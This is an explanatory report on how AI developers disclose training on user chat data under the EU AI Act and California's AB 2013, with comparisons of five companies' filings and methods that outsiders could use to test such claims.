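### The EU's questions about user data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of what it trained the model on. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025. For models that were already on the market, companies have until August 2, 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site. Companies must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

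Two of the questions concern users:

- Did the company train the model on users' interactions with that model, such as their prompts?
- Did it train the model on data from users' interactions with its other products?

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that answers yes to the second question has to describe the products and list the kinds of user data, such as text or images, but no personal information.

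Companies don't have to report on the form how much of their data came from users. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that they report only whether they used a source. They give sizes for all their text or all their images together, in three broad bands. The top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which covers a 3-billion-parameter open model as well as the largest commercial ones. Two companies could therefore submit identical forms even if one trained on a thousand chats and the other on a trillion tokens of chats.

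Even a yes-or-no answer about whether developers train on user data is useful, because not all of them answer yes. The developers of three open models, Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, answered no.

### What five companies answered

OpenAI describes its user data in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its user data in *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The other three summaries in the table are Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

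| Company and model | User data named | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Interactions with products "such as ChatGPT, and Codex" | "May use", subject to settings and opt-outs |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Chats and coding sessions; employees' use of internal models | "May be used" if the user sends feedback or allows it |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Data from Google products, such as chats with Gemini Apps | User consent where the law requires it |
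| Meta, Muse Spark | Data from services "like Facebook and Instagram" | None given |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Interactions with Grok | "May use", subject to settings and opt-outs |

Anthropic, Meta and xAI answered yes to both of the EU's questions. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, so it does train on chats. It probably answered no to the first because it collected the data by August 6, 2026, and released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on September 3, so the public had not yet used that model. People's chats with earlier models come under ChatGPT, one of the "other products". Meta's data runs to June 2026, two months after it released Muse Spark, so the data could include chats with the released model.

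Meta names Facebook and Instagram in its answer but no chatbot, so readers can't tell how much of the user data is conversations with an AI and how much is ordinary posts. Meta also lists public posts from both sites under publicly available datasets.

"May use" is weaker than the yes it accompanies, because it describes what the company is free to do rather than what it did. The wording also tends to stay the same from model to model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes user data in the same words as the summary for GPT-6 Astra, except for the model's name. OpenAI could therefore have doubled or halved the amount of user data it trained on between the two models without changing the description.

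None of the five specifies which training stage uses its user data. Anthropic comes closest, because it lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its training text, but it doesn't say who wrote those prompts. It lists similar data among its training images, but it reports only text as user data, so the image prompts presumably didn't come from users.

The form also suits preference data poorly, because one comparison can fall under three headings. When a contractor chooses between two model completions for a ChatGPT user's prompt, the prompt is user data, the completions are synthetic data, and the contractor's choice probably belongs under "other sources".

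Other disclosures are less specific. Meta writes on its transparency site that it trains "mostly" on unlabeled data from public and licensed sources, which is about as close as these companies come to giving a proportion. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* credits Google with telling people that it trains on their data, but not with disclosing which products supplied the data for its flagship model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, but does not mention users. Anthropic's answers for Opus 5 show that such an omission does not necessarily mean that no user data was used.

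### Missing and late summaries

At first, the largest companies did not use the EU's form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes OpenAI and Google for releasing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only brief descriptions of their training data. Google's first summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated July 2, 2026, about seven months after the model's release, although the Commission requires one by the release date. It covers a family of models, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a single statement about user data.

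The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It is now investigating whether companies have complied, according to *GPAI Training Transparency* by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and made a preliminary list of 46 models that seemed to need one but had none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) acknowledges that Sol might not need its own summary if OpenAI built it on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

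Chinese developers have started to file summaries too. By August the lab had found only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, but its December list also includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The lab gave DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for transparency, while the five models in the table each got a C or C+.

The grades follow a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) and reflect six qualities, including clarity, completeness and correctness. For example, AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's answers on user data 100 out of 100 for correctness, but 0 for clarity and 42 for completeness. The reviewers mainly object that Anthropic does not list the services that collected the data.

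### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system that they offer to Californians and released or substantially changed in 2022 or later. The law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information.

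OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short statement covering all of the company's systems. It lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" as one source, a category that combines users' private questions with contractors' paid work. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens", without dividing the total by source or by model.

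Anthropic's statement is more structured, according to Goodwin, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both companies' filings as broad and lacking details about particular datasets. The companies have little reason to disclose more because the law, according to Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, sets no specific penalty. Google also posted its documentation by the deadline, while xAI sued California's attorney general, arguing that the law is unconstitutional.

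### How good the evidence is for each part

| Part of the question | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any user data reaches training | Companies' answers on the EU form | Disclosed |
| Which logs | Consumer products, named as examples | Partly disclosed |
| Which stage | OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update; documents from Project Lily | Disclosed for one update, otherwise reported |
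| How much | Total training data, in broad bands | Unknown |
| Effect on the model | Experiments on smaller models; Cursor's tests on its own products | Inferred for the largest models |

### From "allowed" to "all of it"

People often reason that because a company's terms allow it to train on their chats, it trains on all of them. For that to be true of a particular chat, four things have to hold:

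1. *The terms cover the chat.* They cover most consumer chats, but not those of people who have opted out, and not most business data.
2. *The company still has the chat when it trains.* It may not, if the user deleted the chat or the retention period was short.
3. *The company selects the chat.* This is the weakest step, because companies filter their data, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.
4. *The company uses the chat to change a model.* It might use the chat only to test a model or to see what people ask about.

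Usage logs are so large that developers have good reason to train on only part of them. Suppose 500 million people each send a chatbot 20 messages a week, and each message and its answer total 500 tokens. The log would grow by 5 trillion tokens a week, or 260 trillion a year. Training on all of it would take an enormous amount of computing, and much of the text would be greetings, repeated questions, and answers from older models. Reinforcement learning takes even more computing per prompt, because the model has to generate new completions, often several for each prompt.

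EU filings confirm that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have trained on at least some user data, which King and colleagues could only infer from privacy policies. The filings don't show how much of that data the companies used, which could be anything up to all of it.

### From "not by default" to "never"

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on API data by default, but customers can opt in, so some API data may still be used for training. OpenAI gives some customers free tokens for sharing their data. It has not published how many organizations do so, but if 10,000 each shared a million tokens a day, it would receive 3.65 trillion tokens a year. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra describes data from individuals who use products such as ChatGPT, and does not mention shared API traffic.

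Usage data can also enter training when someone submits feedback on a bad answer. The business that built an app may also train on its own logs, as Cursor does, but this is separate from what OpenAI or Anthropic does with API traffic.

User data can also affect a model that never trains on it directly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on user data, then used GPT-5.5 to write some of the synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. A 2025 chat used to train GPT-5.5 could therefore faintly influence GPT-6 Astra, even if the user had since opted out.

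For an API customer that has not opted in to data sharing and sends no feedback, "not by default" should mean that the company does not train on its data. There is good reason to believe this promise, because a company that secretly broke it would risk lawsuits and the loss of its business customers, but the customer is still relying on the company's word.

### Share and influence

Even an exact percentage could mislead, because it depends on what the company counts. Suppose a company pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens, then uses 1 million user prompts, averaging 200 tokens, for all of its reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 completions of 2,000 tokens for each prompt.

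| What the company counts | Users' share |
|---|---|
| All text in training | 0.002% |
| Text in reinforcement learning, including the model's completions | 0.6% |
| Prompts in reinforcement learning | 100% |

All three figures are correct, so a company could publish the first to reassure its users, and a critic could publish the last. InstructGPT is a real example of the last, because customers wrote every prompt used in its reinforcement learning.

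The 100% figure doesn't measure influence either, because the reward determines what the model learns from practicing on those prompts. The same million prompts could make a model terse under one reward and chatty under another. A small amount of feedback can matter more than a large number of prompts if it is used in the reward, as the hearts were in Han and colleagues' experiment.

Training on a large share of usage data can also have little effect. If a company added a trillion tokens of chats to pretraining, the model might learn little beyond what it would have learned from the web.

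The direct way to measure user data's influence is to train the model twice, with and without the data, and compare the results. The difference depends on what replaces the missing data. If a model scores 70 with users' prompts, 64 with nothing in their place and 69 with synthetic prompts, the users' prompts add six points compared with no replacement but only one compared with synthetic prompts. Companies can run this comparison on the later stages of training without repeating pretraining, but outsiders can't because they have neither the data nor the unfinished model.

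### What outsiders can test

#### Planted text

A user can type a made-up fact into a chat that the company may train on, then test whether a later model has learned it. The user might write, for example, that a fictional innkeeper owns 4,183 kettles, with the number picked at random from 10,000 possibilities. If the later model ranks 4,183 as the most likely number, this is unlikely to be luck, because a model not trained on the sentence would do so only about once in 10,000 tries.

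If a model reproduces a sentence from a user's prompt, this shows that the sentence reached training, provided it never appeared anywhere else. Failure to reproduce it shows very little, because the company may have filtered it out, or the model may have seen it once and not memorized it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own completions, so it may never learn to reproduce the prompt.

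This makes it hard to estimate how many chats the company trained on from the number of hits. Suppose testers plant 1,000 such facts, one per chat, and a new model reproduces 30 of them. The company used 3% of the planted chats if the test detects every chat used, but 30% if it detects only one in ten. To find the detection rate, the testers would need the company to train on a known set of planted facts.

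#### Membership inference

Membership inference works on ordinary text. Models tend to find text they trained on slightly more predictable than similar text they did not train on, so a tester looks for conversations that the model predicts unusually well. The test makes mistakes in both directions, and the estimated share of conversations in training has to allow for them:

share = (flagged − false alarms) / (detection rate − false alarms)

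When the true share is small, a small error in the test's false alarm rate can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the test flags 5.5% of conversations, detects 60% of those the model trained on, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The estimated share is (5.5 − 5) / (60 − 5), or about 0.9%. If the false alarm rate is really 4.5%, the estimate doubles to 1.8%, and if it is 5.5%, the estimate is zero.

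To measure the false alarm rate, testers need conversations that the company definitely did not use. Chats from people who opted out might work, but those people may write about different things than other users. Testers also usually see only a chatbot's answers, not the probabilities that the test needs. Even when a match is correct, they can't tell from it how the text got into training, because a web crawler might have found the chat through a public link the user shared.

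#### Audits

An auditor with access to the company's records could count the conversations at each stage and measure their effect by having the company repeat its fine-tuning without them. An audit is therefore the only one of these methods that could answer all four parts of the question.

An audit would depend on good provenance records. If a model has rewritten a user's question to remove personal details, or based ten synthetic prompts on it, the auditor would have to decide whether the results still count as user data and whether anyone can trace them to the original question. Maynard notes that nobody currently audits what companies write on the EU form.

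#### Court discovery

In a lawsuit, the other side can demand a company's internal documents and question its employees under oath. This could produce lists of datasets, rules for selecting chats and records of what a particular model was trained on. Such evidence would be stronger than the company's public statements, since lying under oath is a crime.

Discovery in a lawsuit covers only what is relevant to the case. A copyright suit may focus on books and news articles, and a privacy suit may focus on who read the chats rather than on how they changed the model. The evidence may describe one model from several years ago. Courts can also keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement can end a case before anything becomes public. The order to preserve chat logs in *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI also doesn't show how much usage data was trained on, since a company can hold a huge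 number of chats without training on them.
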